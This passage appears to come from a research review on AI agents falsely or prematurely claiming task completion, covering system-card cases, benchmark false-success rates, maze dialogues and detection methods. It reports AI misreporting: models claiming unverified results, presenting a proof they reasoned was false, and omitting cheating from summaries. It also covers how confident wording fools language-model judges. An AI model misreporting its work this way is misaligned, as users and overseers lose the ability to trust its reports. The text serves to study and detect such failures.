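A model may also have learned to report success because training rewarded it. If training rewards work that looks complete and nobody checks it properly, a false report of success gets the same reward as a true one. The model could then falsely claim completion without being mistaken about the task state.

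System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, contain clear cases of models making false claims about their work. The news site Forkast describes one from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not been.

According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a rate of dishonest summaries of coding work of 4.6 percent for Fable 5, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap suggests that false reporting depends heavily on how developers build a model. But the two models differ in many ways, and the figures don't show what caused the gap.

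*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a far lower figure for dishonest behaviour, fewer than two in a million monitored completions (0.0002 percent). A completion here is any single output of the model, and many outputs contain no report that could be false. The figure also includes dishonesty other than premature claims. In one case, the model pretended to do a trial run while posting to GitHub, a site for sharing code, so it had done more than it admitted.

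A false report is an error if the model has misjudged the task state, and deceptive if the model has recognised that the work isn't done. The reasoning some models write before answering occasionally shows which it is. Taucher (2025), in the forum thread *System card*, quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The model concluded in its scratchpad that a theorem it had to prove could not be true, then presented a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. Forkast reports a similar mismatch in GPT-5.6, whose summaries for users often omitted conduct that its reasoning described as cheating.

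Misjudging the task doesn't explain these cases, but it could explain the early "ACTI!" in the maze, because a model that is mistaken about its position can send exactly the same message as one that knowingly makes a false claim. The model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal which happened, since the model may rationalise a false success there too.

The Claude Opus 4 example comes from a review of the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning, but a single case can't show that the training taught the model to misreport. To show that, researchers would have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks where it can tell that it has failed.

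### Which causes have experimental support

Early answers and short-sighted rewards are the explanations with the best experimental support. Training models to wait for information improved their results, as did rewarding them for how the conversation turns out, although neither experiment counted premature claims of completion. The evidence that models lose track is less direct. They stick to their own earlier answers, but the idea that they treat planned moves as completed ones is conjecture.

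Urgent prompts, prominent closing phrases and agreeable partners are also still only conjectured causes of premature claims. Laboratories have documented cases where a model's report was false and contradicted its own reasoning, but the evidence does not show that training taught models to make such reports. None of the six proposed causes yet explains why the problem stood out in Cohere's models.

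## Finding premature claims in transcripts

To find a premature claim, a researcher has to establish what the agent claimed and how far the task had got at that moment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Locate every completion claim and note its turn and speaker.
2. Reconstruct the task state at that turn from the agreed moves or the function calls, without counting the claim as evidence.
3. Compare the two. If the task was unfinished at that turn, the claim was premature.
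4. Classify the run by how it ended, for instance as a success, a false success, a missed ending or a failure that the agent admitted.

### The procedure on a short maze transcript

Suppose A and B start the invented maze again, six moves from the goal in the bottom right corner. A move counts as made once both agents agree to it, as in the rules Davidson and colleagues gave their agents. This harness stops the dialogue only if a message ends with "ACTI!".

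| Turn | Summary of the message | Agreed position afterwards | Moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proposes going right | Row 1, column 1 | 6 |
| 2 | B agrees and proposes right again | Row 1, column 2 | 5 |
| 3 | A agrees and proposes down | Row 1, column 3 | 4 |
| 4 | B agrees, proposes down and adds, "We can say ACTI! after three more moves." | Row 2, column 3 | 3 |
| 5 | A agrees and proposes down again | Row 3, column 3 | 2 |
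| 6 | B agrees, adds that they then went right, and ends, "We made it. ACTI!" | Row 4, column 3 | 1 |

A text search for the completion phrase finds turns 4 and 6. In turn 4, B mentions the phrase without claiming success and correctly says that three moves remain. In turn 6, B claims that they have finished.

The messages contain six moves that together make a complete route to the goal. But A never agreed to the last one, so the pair had made only five moves and B's claim was premature. Because the harness stopped the run at that claim, the run is both a false success and a truncation.

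If the harness had let the pair continue until it reached the goal, the claim in turn 6 would still have been premature, but searching only the closing messages would have missed it.

Reconstructing the position is harder when the agents mean different things by the same words. In one dialogue from Davidson and colleagues, two copies of grok-3 wrote coordinates in opposite orders without noticing, so (1,2) meant a different cell to each. A coder then has to choose one agent's reading or record that the pair had no agreed position.

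Researchers can do all of this by reading, or automate parts of it. Each method needs different material and has different blind spots.

| Method | Needs | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | The full transcript, the true task state and a coding guide | Rare cases, because people can read only a sample |
| Word patterns | A separate record of whether the task succeeded | Claims in unexpected wording |
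| Word-frequency classifier | Labelled dialogues from the same kind of task | False successes in a new domain or style |
| Language-model judge | The transcript and a prompt | False claims in confident wording |
| Rules applied to the log | Recorded actions and explicit requirements | Anything the rules leave out, often including the agent's reply |

### False successes in 9,876 customer-service dialogues

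Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 airline, retail and telecom service dialogues from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The dialogues come from what Advani calls eight model families, although some of these share a developer, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The benchmark records whether each task succeeded. Advani took the 1,730 failures and searched the agent's closing message in each for two sets of word patterns. One set catches claims of success, such as "successfully", "has been", "all set" or a refund with a dollar amount. The other catches admissions such as "I cannot" or "unable to process", and announcements of a transfer to a human. A run counts as a false success if the message matches only the first set, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

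| Domain | Dialogues | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. The 616 false successes make up 36 percent of failures but about 6 percent of all dialogues. In the airline and retail domains, roughly one dialogue in ten was a false success.

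To check the labels, a human reader classified 200 of the failures, half labelled as false successes and half as honest failures, and saw each label only after making a decision. The reader agreed with the patterns in 91.5 percent of cases, and Advani reports a Cohen's κ of 0.86. This statistic corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. The published counts give a κ of about 0.84 instead of 0.86, which is still high. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the reader found the message ambiguous because it mixed assertion with hedging.

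The check left out the 361 failures that the patterns could not classify. If all of those were false successes, false successes would rise from 36 to 56 percent of failures. The patterns also don't test whether the claimed action took place. An agent that refunded the wrong order and wrote "your refund has been processed" would count as a false success because it presented a failed task as finished, even though it did issue a refund.

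The share of each model's failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, and was 30 to 35 percent for the two Claude models.

The Qwen model falsely claimed success even when it reasoned at length. Advani found that it used its written reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, instead of checking whether it had. This reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in the false successes, compared with 486 for other models, and stood out for phrases such as "successfully" and "inform the customer". These differences may reflect how the model writes in general. Comparing this reasoning with the model's reasoning in successful runs would show whether they are specific to false claims.

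### A replication without word patterns

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for payments, shopping and music. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Automatic tests check the result. The agent reported success in 1,425 (75.8 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a success or fail report.

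The 75.8 percent figure covers only the two agent designs, out of four, that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so their reports carried no information. The two included designs reported success 2,014 times in total, and about 71 percent of those reports were false.

Advani also left out runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything. The two designs had 1,042 of these, and if all of them failed, the share of failures with a false report would drop to 49 percent. The models in Advani's study, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are much older than those in the τ²-bench study.

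### How well language models detect false success

Advani next tested whether software could pick out false successes without knowing the true outcome. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each dialogue a suspicion score, s. AUROC is the probability that a random false success F gets a higher score than a random genuine success T, with ties counting half:

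AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ P(s(F) = s(T))

Suppose a detector gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score genuine successes higher than false ones.

Five language models judged a test set of 295 dialogues under five sets of instructions, which included a checklist and a request to go through the dialogue turn by turn. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the dialogues without their closing messages. All five judges, which also included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are older than today's leading models, so this result is not an upper limit for judges in general.

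The judges seem to have treated confident closing language as evidence of success. Dialogues with wording such as "has been processed" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than dialogues in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani measured how well the judges separated false successes from honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges usually rated the false success as more complete even though both tasks had failed.

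Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, which fits this explanation. However, the test set had only about 100 dialogues of each type, so gains of a few hundredths may be noise.

Advani also gave three judges the full task specification, which seems to have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat. Its score on complete dialogues was 0.576 without the specification and 0.632 with it. GPT-4o improved from 0.488 to 0.529, and Llama 3.3-70B did not improve. Advani concluded that the judges had enough information but failed to use it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 without the specification. But that score comes from dialogues without closing messages, while the judges with the specification read complete dialogues.

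The AppWorld test provides much less information about judges. Their best AUROC was 0.54, but the test set contained only failed runs, half with a report of success and half with a report of failure, so a perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score 0.5.

### Classifiers that count words

Much simpler classifiers did better on τ²-bench. Advani's classifiers count the words and word pairs in a dialogue, give less weight to those that appear in many dialogues, and learn from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. On tasks absent from the training data, two of them reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83. DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, also reached 0.83. A word-frequency classifier takes about a millisecond per dialogue, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

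Two checks suggest that the classifier does more than relearn the word patterns that produced its labels. Removing the 30 most informative words and word pairs lowered its score by 0.001. In an easier test, where the same tasks could appear in training, training on everything except the closing message gave a score of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.

Some of the performance may come from recognising the domain. Only 15 of the 616 false successes were in telecom, but 44 percent of the genuine successes were. A detector that only separated telecom dialogues from the rest would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.71. Domain recognition is probably not the whole explanation, because a classifier also scored 0.83 on the judges' test set, which Advani describes as balanced across domains.

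The classifiers transfer poorly between domains. The best one averaged about 0.69 when trained on airline dialogues and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83.

The classifiers also raise many false alarms. If the tree-based classifier flags the most suspicious 10 percent of dialogues, it catches 72 percent of the false successes, but only half of its flags are correct. That may be good enough to choose dialogues for a person to read, but not to score runs automatically.

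At the same flag rate, Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13 percent of false successes. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the two results come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. The share follows from the published figures:

share of false successes = precision × flag rate / recall

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of false successes that the detector catches. Recall equals precision times the share of dialogues flagged, divided by the share that are false successes. That is 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or 7 percent, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or 45 percent, for the judge. If 45 percent of the dialogues are false successes, a detector that flags 10 percent of the dialogues can catch at most 22 percent of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC doesn't depend on the share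 of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the better comparison.

In a final test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to confidently claim success. The classifier then flagged 10 dialogues it had not flagged before, and Advani presents these changes as the measure of the classifier's vulnerability. But all 50 rewritten dialogues are false successes by the study's own definition, so the 40 that the classifier missed are more worrying.

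### The low rate in telecom

False successes made up only 3 percent of telecom failures. The simulated user in these tasks can test its own phone, so it is likely to object when an agent wrongly announces a repair. Advani proposes this explanation as a hypothesis, not an established cause, because telecom was the only domain with such a user and it differs from the others in several ways.

One difference is vocabulary. The word patterns mostly describe refunds, bookings and orders, so they don't match "your internet is working again". If that sentence followed "I am sorry about the trouble", the patterns would label the run an honest failure. Counting every ambiguous telecom failure as a false success would raise the share from 3 to 21 percent, still less than half the share in the other domains. This count would still miss claims that the patterns had labelled as honest failures.

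Transfers to human staff may also lower the rate. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, checked 456 telecom runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 20 rules. In 269 of these runs, the agent transferred the customer to a human, after which the policy requires the agent to send a fixed sentence. An agent that ends this way has little opportunity to claim success, and Advani's patterns classify a transfer announcement as an honest failure.

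Huang's data also suggest that false claims are more common in telecom than the 3 percent figure implies. A check for unsupported claims and purchases flagged 46 of the 231 failed runs, at most five of them only because of a purchase. So in at least 41 failed runs, or 18 percent, the agent ended by claiming that the fault was fixed without a healthy test result after its last change. The older model and the different method prevent a direct comparison with Advani's figure. Running the same telecom tasks with and without the simulated user's ability to check the phone would test the hypothesis properly.

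### Rules that check the log

Rules can check a claim against recorded events instead of relying on its wording. Under Huang's rule, an agent may claim to have fixed a fault only if a diagnostic test has come back healthy since its last change. Of 181 closing claims, 123 broke this rule. But an unsupported claim can still be true, and 71 of the 117 runs that Huang flagged for unsupported claims or purchases passed the benchmark. The rule tests only whether the agent had grounds for its claim, so checking whether the claim was right requires the final task state.

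A rule-based checker finds only the faults its rules cover. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and planted one fault in each of 300 copies of correct runs. A checker with eight rules caught all 50 runs that stopped too early and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It missed all 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, because none of its rules examined the reply.

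A language-model judge told to check each step caught 48 of the 50 early stops, also without false alarms. But it did not reliably compare the reply with the log, and it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. One it missed was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the log contained no subscription.

The judge did worse on natural errors than on planted ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, the rules and an outcome check found 13 early stops. On a rerun, the step-by-step judge passed 7 of them. In all 7, the agent's reply read as though it had resolved the case. The sample is small and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the result fits Advani's explanation that confident endings mislead judges.

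A high catch rate can mislead if the judge also flags clean runs. In Mohammadi's tests, a judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged all 50 early stops, but it also flagged 34 percent of the same runs without the planted faults. A smaller judge flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it caught nearly every fault but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define a check that comes closest to asking whether the goal was met at the last step. Their tool, AgentScope, extracts the conditions for finishing from the instructions and reports premature termination if

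¬goalMet(last output, end conditions)

goalMet is normally a call to a language model that compares the agent's output with the instructions without consulting the real task state, so the rule is less strict than it looks. In the worked maze transcript, the instructions require the agents to say "ACTI!" after reaching the goal. B says in its last message that they made it and includes the phrase, so the message could pass even though the pair is one move short. The check is better suited to catching agents that stop without delivering an answer than agents that falsely claim to have finished.

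Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 runs with planted failures of ten types, which they verified by hand. Using GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the exact step of the failure in about 30 percent of runs and the right type in 42 to 46 percent. Given a single prompt instead, the same models found the exact step in at most 4 percent and the right type in about 20 percent. AgentScope is clearly better than a single prompt, but its labels are too unreliable to measure the rate of premature claims without a human check.

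A rule and a judge can agree on most runs largely because both reject most answers. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based check of whether answers had support in the log agreed with a judge on 77.6 percent of 1,917 runs. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge 6.4 percent, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance, and κ was only 0.09. These figures also imply that the rule rejected roughly six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted.

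### Taking the facts from the log and the claim from the text

Researchers can combine the two approaches by using a program to establish what happened and a language model only to interpret the claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used this method to study coding agents that had to review collections of at least 100 files. The study tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

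A program counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file uncovered. A judge then received the agent's report and the list of covered and uncovered files, but not the transcript, and classified what the agent claimed in the report. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6 percent it admitted it.

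This method distinguishes failing to mention unfinished work from falsely claiming completion, which matters when comparing models. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 65.9 percent. Counting both as premature claims would make the model look much more prone to false statements than it was.

The judge can't be misled about which files the agent covered, but it can still misread the report. The program is also lenient, because it counts a file as covered if the agent read just one line of it. In 17.8 percent of the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and Smyth and colleagues did not count any claim of a full reading in those runs as false.

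For maze dialogues, a program could replay the agreed moves and give the judge the true position at each turn. The judge would then only have to decide whether a message claims completion or merely mentions the phrase. The replay would still require extracting the agreed moves from free conversation, a task Davidson and colleagues gave their grader.

### Reading by hand

Davidson and colleagues discovered command-a's early use of "ACTI!" by inspecting transcripts. This established that the behaviour exists, but estimating its rate requires a random sample and a fixed coding guide. The guide should separate claims from mentions, state when a move counts as made, and include a category for messages that both assert success and hedge. Coders should reconstruct the position before they read the claim, since a confident message may influence them too.

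Even a fairly large sample can miss a rare behaviour. If a coder finds no premature claims in n independent dialogues, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 dialogues, u is 3 percent. Huang points out that repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The 456 telecom runs consist of four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so for a rule that no run broke, Huang sets n to 114 and gets a limit of 2.6 percent. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66 percent. The same applies to dialogues that share a maze, so coders learn more from one dialogue in each of 100 mazes than from ten dialogues in each of ten mazes.

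## How early endings lower measured performance

A premature claim that ends a dialogue lowers the measured success rate only if the pair would otherwise have reached the goal. The size of the error therefore depends on how often premature claims end dialogues and how many of those dialogues would otherwise have succeeded. Davidson and colleagues mention the problem but don't calculate its size. The calculation below is not theirs, but it requires only their stopping rule and definition of success.

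### The share of successes that goes missing

Suppose the harness stops each dialogue at the completion phrase and scores it 1 if the pair reached the goal and 0 otherwise. Let M be the measured success rate, q the share of all dialogues ended by a premature claim, and r the share of those in which the pair would have succeeded had the dialogue continued.

Every stopped dialogue counts as 0. If the harness ignored premature claims, a share r of the stopped dialogues would become successes and the others would remain failures. The uninterrupted success rate U would then be M + q·r, so

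M = U − q·r

Researchers can count q in the transcripts, but they can't observe r, because the harness cut off the part of the dialogue that would have shown it. All they know is that r lies between 0 and 1, which gives

M ≤ U ≤ M + q

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 dialogues, 30 pairs reach the goal and say so, 40 stop after prematurely claiming that the task is complete, and 30 fail in some other way. The table uses an assumed value of 0.35 for r.

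| What happened | Dialogues | Measured successes | Successes if the harness ignored premature claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair reached the goal and said so | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Premature claim ended the dialogue | 40 | 0 | 14 |
| Pair failed in some other way | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 44 |

The measured rate is 30 percent and the uninterrupted rate is 44 percent. If r were unknown, we could say only that the uninterrupted rate lies between 30 and 70 percent. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With 100 dialogues, each limit has a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points.

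The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The score comes from the real task state, so a dialogue that stops short of the goal counts as a failure whatever the agents say.
- The harness ignores only premature claims and still stops at correct ones.
- The agents behave the same way up to the claim under both stopping rules.
- r refers to one particular way of continuing, with a fixed turn limit and a fixed response to the false claim.

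The second assumption matters because agents sometimes undo finished work. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved every version of the code that agents wrote while fixing software bugs, and later ran each version through tests the agents had not seen. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and the benchmark, the agent later broke it and ended with a faulty one. A maze pair could also move off the goal if the harness ignored its correct claim. At a rate of 8 percent, two or three of the 30 successful pairs in the example would end in failure.

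The fourth assumption means that r depends on how the harness handles a false claim, as well as on the model. If the harness passes the claim on, the partner may object or agree. If the harness replies that the pair has not reached the goal, more pairs will probably recover. Each version therefore has its own r and its own uninterrupted rate.

In the maze experiment, q may be large for many models besides Cohere's. Davidson and colleagues report that failures rarely came from hitting the 50-turn limit. Apart from technical faults, only the completion phrase could end a dialogue before that limit, so most failed dialogues must have contained it.

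These pairs did not necessarily all lose a likely success. Some had probably walked through a wall without noticing and believed they were at the goal. They had already lost the game by then, so they lower r. Others may have used the phrase to end a game they knew they had lost. In one transcript, two gemini-2.5-pro agents noticed that they had moved into a wall and agreed that they had lost. If q were large and r small, the bounds would be very wide even though the actual error was small.

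### Whether the published scores are lower bounds

Davidson and colleagues write that the Command models' results "should be seen as a lower bound on actual performance". This is correct for binary success under the four assumptions, because q·r can't be negative. The bound could fail if the grader accepted moves that the agents only claimed to have made, since false successes would raise the score.

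However, the statement is not strictly true of the paper's main results, which are weighted outcomes. The weighted outcome is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance left to the goal. A pair that stops early keeps partial credit for its progress toward the goal, and it can lose that credit by continuing.

In the invented maze introduced earlier, A and B stop three moves from the goal on a six-move route, so they score (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. If the harness let them continue and they turned into a dead end five moves from the goal and stayed there until the turn limit, they would score (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17. Their binary score is 0 in both cases, but their weighted outcome is a third of a point lower if they continue. It would be negative if they ended up farther from the goal than they started.

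Only legal moves away from the goal lower the score. Walking into a wall does not, because Davidson and colleagues measure the distance from the last valid position. In one maze, two claude-opus-4.1 agents took such detours, visiting almost every open cell on their way to the goal and using all 50 turns. A slightly lower turn limit would have turned their success into a failure and might have ended the run while they were in a side passage.

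The condition under which the lower bound still holds is easy to derive. Let w be the average weighted outcome of the stopped dialogues at the moment they stop. If they continue, a share r reaches the goal and scores 1, while the others fail with an average score of x. The weighted outcome over all dialogues then changes by

q · [r + (1 − r)·x − w]

The published score is a lower bound only if the expression in brackets is not negative. If the 40 stopped pairs in the example were halfway to the goal on average, w is 0.5. With r at 0.35, x must be at least 0.23 to meet this condition. If the pairs that continue and fail end up below 0.23 on average, the weighted outcome falls even though the success rate rises from 30 to 44 percent.

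The maze results suggest that this would be unusual. When paired with a copy of itself, gpt-4.1-mini had a weighted outcome of 0.39 and a success rate of 1 percent, so its failed dialogues averaged about 0.38. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for grok-3 and 0.42 for gpt-4.1. All three are above 0.23, so the lower bound probably holds on average for pairs that stop halfway. It is less certain for pairs that stop close to the goal, since they have more credit to lose, although they also need fewer correct moves to succeed.

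### Estimating r

An experiment in which false claims do not end the dialogue might provide a value for r. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents, 100 on each of four puzzles. In one, the agents place noughts and crosses on a shared grid to match a target, but each can place only one of the two symbols. In another, one agent sees a map and directs a partner who can move but can't see it. The other two involve describing abstract shapes and finding the differences between two pictures. A conversation ended only when the pair had solved the puzzle or used 30 turns.

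The pairs succeeded in 60.5 percent of conversations. The success rate was 37 percent among conversations still open at turn 12 and 19 percent among those still open at turn 20. These figures could be used, with caution, as r for dialogues stopped at those points. In the 100-dialogue example, they would give uninterrupted rates of about 45 and 38 percent.

One reason not to do so is that the mix of puzzles changes as the conversations get longer. Successful pairs needed a median of 4 turns for the grid and 5 for the pictures, but 13 for the shapes and 19 for the map. A grid conversation still open at turn 12 has therefore taken three times the median for successful pairs, whereas a map conversation at turn 12 may be going well.

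In the published figures, all 158 failed conversations ran to the turn limit, so a 19 percent success rate at turn 20 implies that about 37 successes came after turn 20. The map puzzle alone had 55 successes, half of them at turn 19 or later, so it probably accounted for most of the 37. The pooled rate describes none of the four puzzles well, and a maze with a 50-turn limit differs from all four.

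A more serious problem is that premature claims do not stop dialogues at random. PARLEY's 37 percent is an average over all conversations that reached turn 12, while r covers only pairs in which an agent has just made a mistake about the task state. That mistake may be a sign of deeper confusion, which would make r lower than the average. In the household test VIGIL, most false reports of success came from agents that had made no progress. But premature claims may also be more likely near the goal, where an agent has to imagine only one move to believe the task is finished, and r could then be higher.

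Some dialogues may also be likely to fail from the start. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can use a model's internal activations from the first round of interaction to predict whether an agent will eventually fail. If the causes of these failures also lead agents to claim success too early, the dialogues that ended early would have done worse than the others even with unlimited turns.

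Hernandez and Wilson also provide some evidence about pairs that lose track of what they have finished. They had GPT-4o list the errors in each conversation, then grouped the 1,621 errors into six types. The largest type, which they call verification, includes premature declarations of completion and other failures to check progress. In one grid conversation, a tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the tool.

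Verification errors appeared in 89.3 percent of the successful conversations and 70.3 percent of the failed ones. By those figures, about 66 percent of the conversations with such an error succeeded, compared with about 36 percent of those without one. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs did more checking and so had more opportunities to make these errors. The errors were also most common in the two easier puzzles. However, in a statistical model that accounted for the puzzle and the other error types, verification errors were associated with failure.

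The 66 percent is therefore not an estimate of r either, though it suggests that a pair can recover from this kind of error if the harness allows it. A better estimate would be the share of pairs in PARLEY's logs that went on to succeed after a premature declaration. Even that figure would apply to puzzles with feedback from tools, which the maze agents did not have.

A pair's usual success rate from a fresh start is no substitute for r. It could easily be too high, because a half-finished task can be harder than a new one. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave three agents tasks they had solved from a clean start, this time with earlier work already in place. The agents failed 62 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because the comparison includes only tasks on which the first attempt succeeded, and some of those successes may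 have been lucky. The drop may also be smaller for a pair continuing its own dialogue, which knows its history better than an agent that inherits someone else's work.

### Continuing from the point where the dialogue stopped

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to measuring r because it compares different stopping rules from the same unfinished starting points. Single agents answered questions about generated data. Under one rule, a controller with fairly permissive checks decided whether the agent could finish. Under a stricter rule, a program let the agent finish only if it could trace every required answer to a record in the log and recompute it.

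In the 66 runs that started with unfinished work, the controller accepted 40 premature endings, while the strict program accepted none. With the strict program, the number of properly supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132. The 132 runs include 66 that started with the work already finished. Both programs accepted all of those, so the five additional completions came from the unfinished tasks. Preventing 40 premature endings produced only five more completions, which puts r at about 0.13. Liu does not calculate this ratio, and the published confidence interval for the gain is consistent with values from 0 to about 0.3.

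This is a rough estimate for a different setting. The agents had only four decisions and three further tool calls to recover, and Liu had planted the faults. The model also started afresh under each rule, so the runs were not exact continuations of one another. Still, the result suggests that an agent prevented from ending early may fail to complete the task anyway.

In Liu's other comparison, the new rule also blocked correct endings, contrary to the second assumption. A language-model critic that read the whole log reduced premature endings from 40 to 18, but it blocked the agent from finishing in 21 of the 66 runs where the work was already done. Supported completions fell to 64 out of 132.

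The most direct way to estimate r for the maze would be to restore each stopped dialogue to the point just before the claim took effect and let the same two models continue. Repeating this several times per dialogue would estimate its chance of success, and averaging over all stopped dialogues would give r. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Cim et al., 2026) uses this approach for coding agents, resuming runs from intermediate states to estimate the probability of eventual success.

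Davidson and colleagues already have most of what this would require. In their relay experiments, they froze the first two, four, six or eight turns of a dialogue, then replaced one of the agents with a different model. When two weak models had started the dialogue, switching to the stronger o3 helped less the longer they had been talking. This suggests that r could also depend on how long a pair has been going wrong before the claim, so an estimate from early claims might not apply to late ones.

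### Solo work, rankings and partners

Davidson and colleagues found that models that solved mazes well alone often did much worse in pairs. Early endings lower the joint score by q·r, which widens this measured gap between solo and joint work by the same amount. The solo score is unaffected because a model solving a maze alone submits a complete route after a chance to review it, and no completion phrase can cut its work short. If the models in the 100-dialogue example solved 80 percent of the mazes alone, the measured gap would be 50 points, and 14 of those points would come from early endings.

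Early endings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the maze task without a completion phrase. The agents exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and the software tracked their position. When the agents could write freely, pairs of GPT-4.1-mini and pairs of GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent when it worked alone with the whole map.

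This experiment also had a harsh stopping rule, because a single wrong move ended the maze. Getting from the top left to the bottom right of a six-by-six grid takes at least ten moves. A pair that chose correctly 80 percent of the time would finish only about 11 percent of ten-move mazes, if its errors were independent. The experiment therefore shows that pairs can do very badly without premature claims, but not how much of the gap in the original experiment those claims caused.

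Early endings can also change the order of models in a ranking. Suppose a second model never claims completion too early and solves 38 percent of the mazes with a copy of itself. It ranks above the model in the example, which scored 30 percent. If the harness ignored premature claims, the first model would score 44 percent and rank above the second. In general, ignoring premature claims reverses the order of two models when the lower-scoring model has the larger q·r and the difference in q·r is greater than the difference in measured scores.

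Scores at the lower end of the maze results often differ only slightly, so even a modest correction could reorder some models there. A large jump would require many recoverable dialogues. For command-a, which solved 2 percent of its mazes with a copy of itself, to match gpt-4.1's 23 percent, q·r would have to be 0.21. Even if every stopped pair would have succeeded (r = 1), premature claims would need to have ended at least 21 percent of its dialogues, and with r at 0.35 they would need to have ended 60 percent.

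In mixed pairs, one model can lose points because of what the other says, since either agent can end the dialogue but both share the score. If a careful model works with one that often announces success too early, the careful model's average with that partner falls, even though it made no false claim and had no chance to object. Davidson and colleagues paired Cohere's models only with one another, so no other developer's model lost points this way to a Cohere model.

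The same mechanism can make a model score higher with a different model than with a copy of itself. Suppose a model would end 20 percent of its dialogues early, independently of its partner. Two copies together would end 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of their dialogues early. If the model were instead paired with one that never ends dialogues early, the rate would be only 20 percent. The mixed pair could then score higher even if the new partner were no better at reading maps and planning routes. Recording which model made each claim of completion would show whether this had happened.

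### Bias or failure to collaborate

One could object that the measured score needs no correction, because knowing when a joint task is finished is part of doing it, and an agent that stops halfway has failed as a collaborator. On this view, the pairs in the example succeeded 30 percent of the time, and the 14 additional successes should not count. In the maze experiment, an agent that says the completion phrase early has also broken an instruction.

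Much of the research on agents treats knowing when to stop as part of an agent's performance. Bi and colleagues classify both stopping prematurely and continuing to work after giving the final answer as agent failures. Cim and colleagues argue that knowing when to stop is as critical to a coding agent's performance as producing the right fix. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max was assigned a whole research project. The model wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction", and ended its turn after about 65 seconds. It had run no experiments and scored 0.

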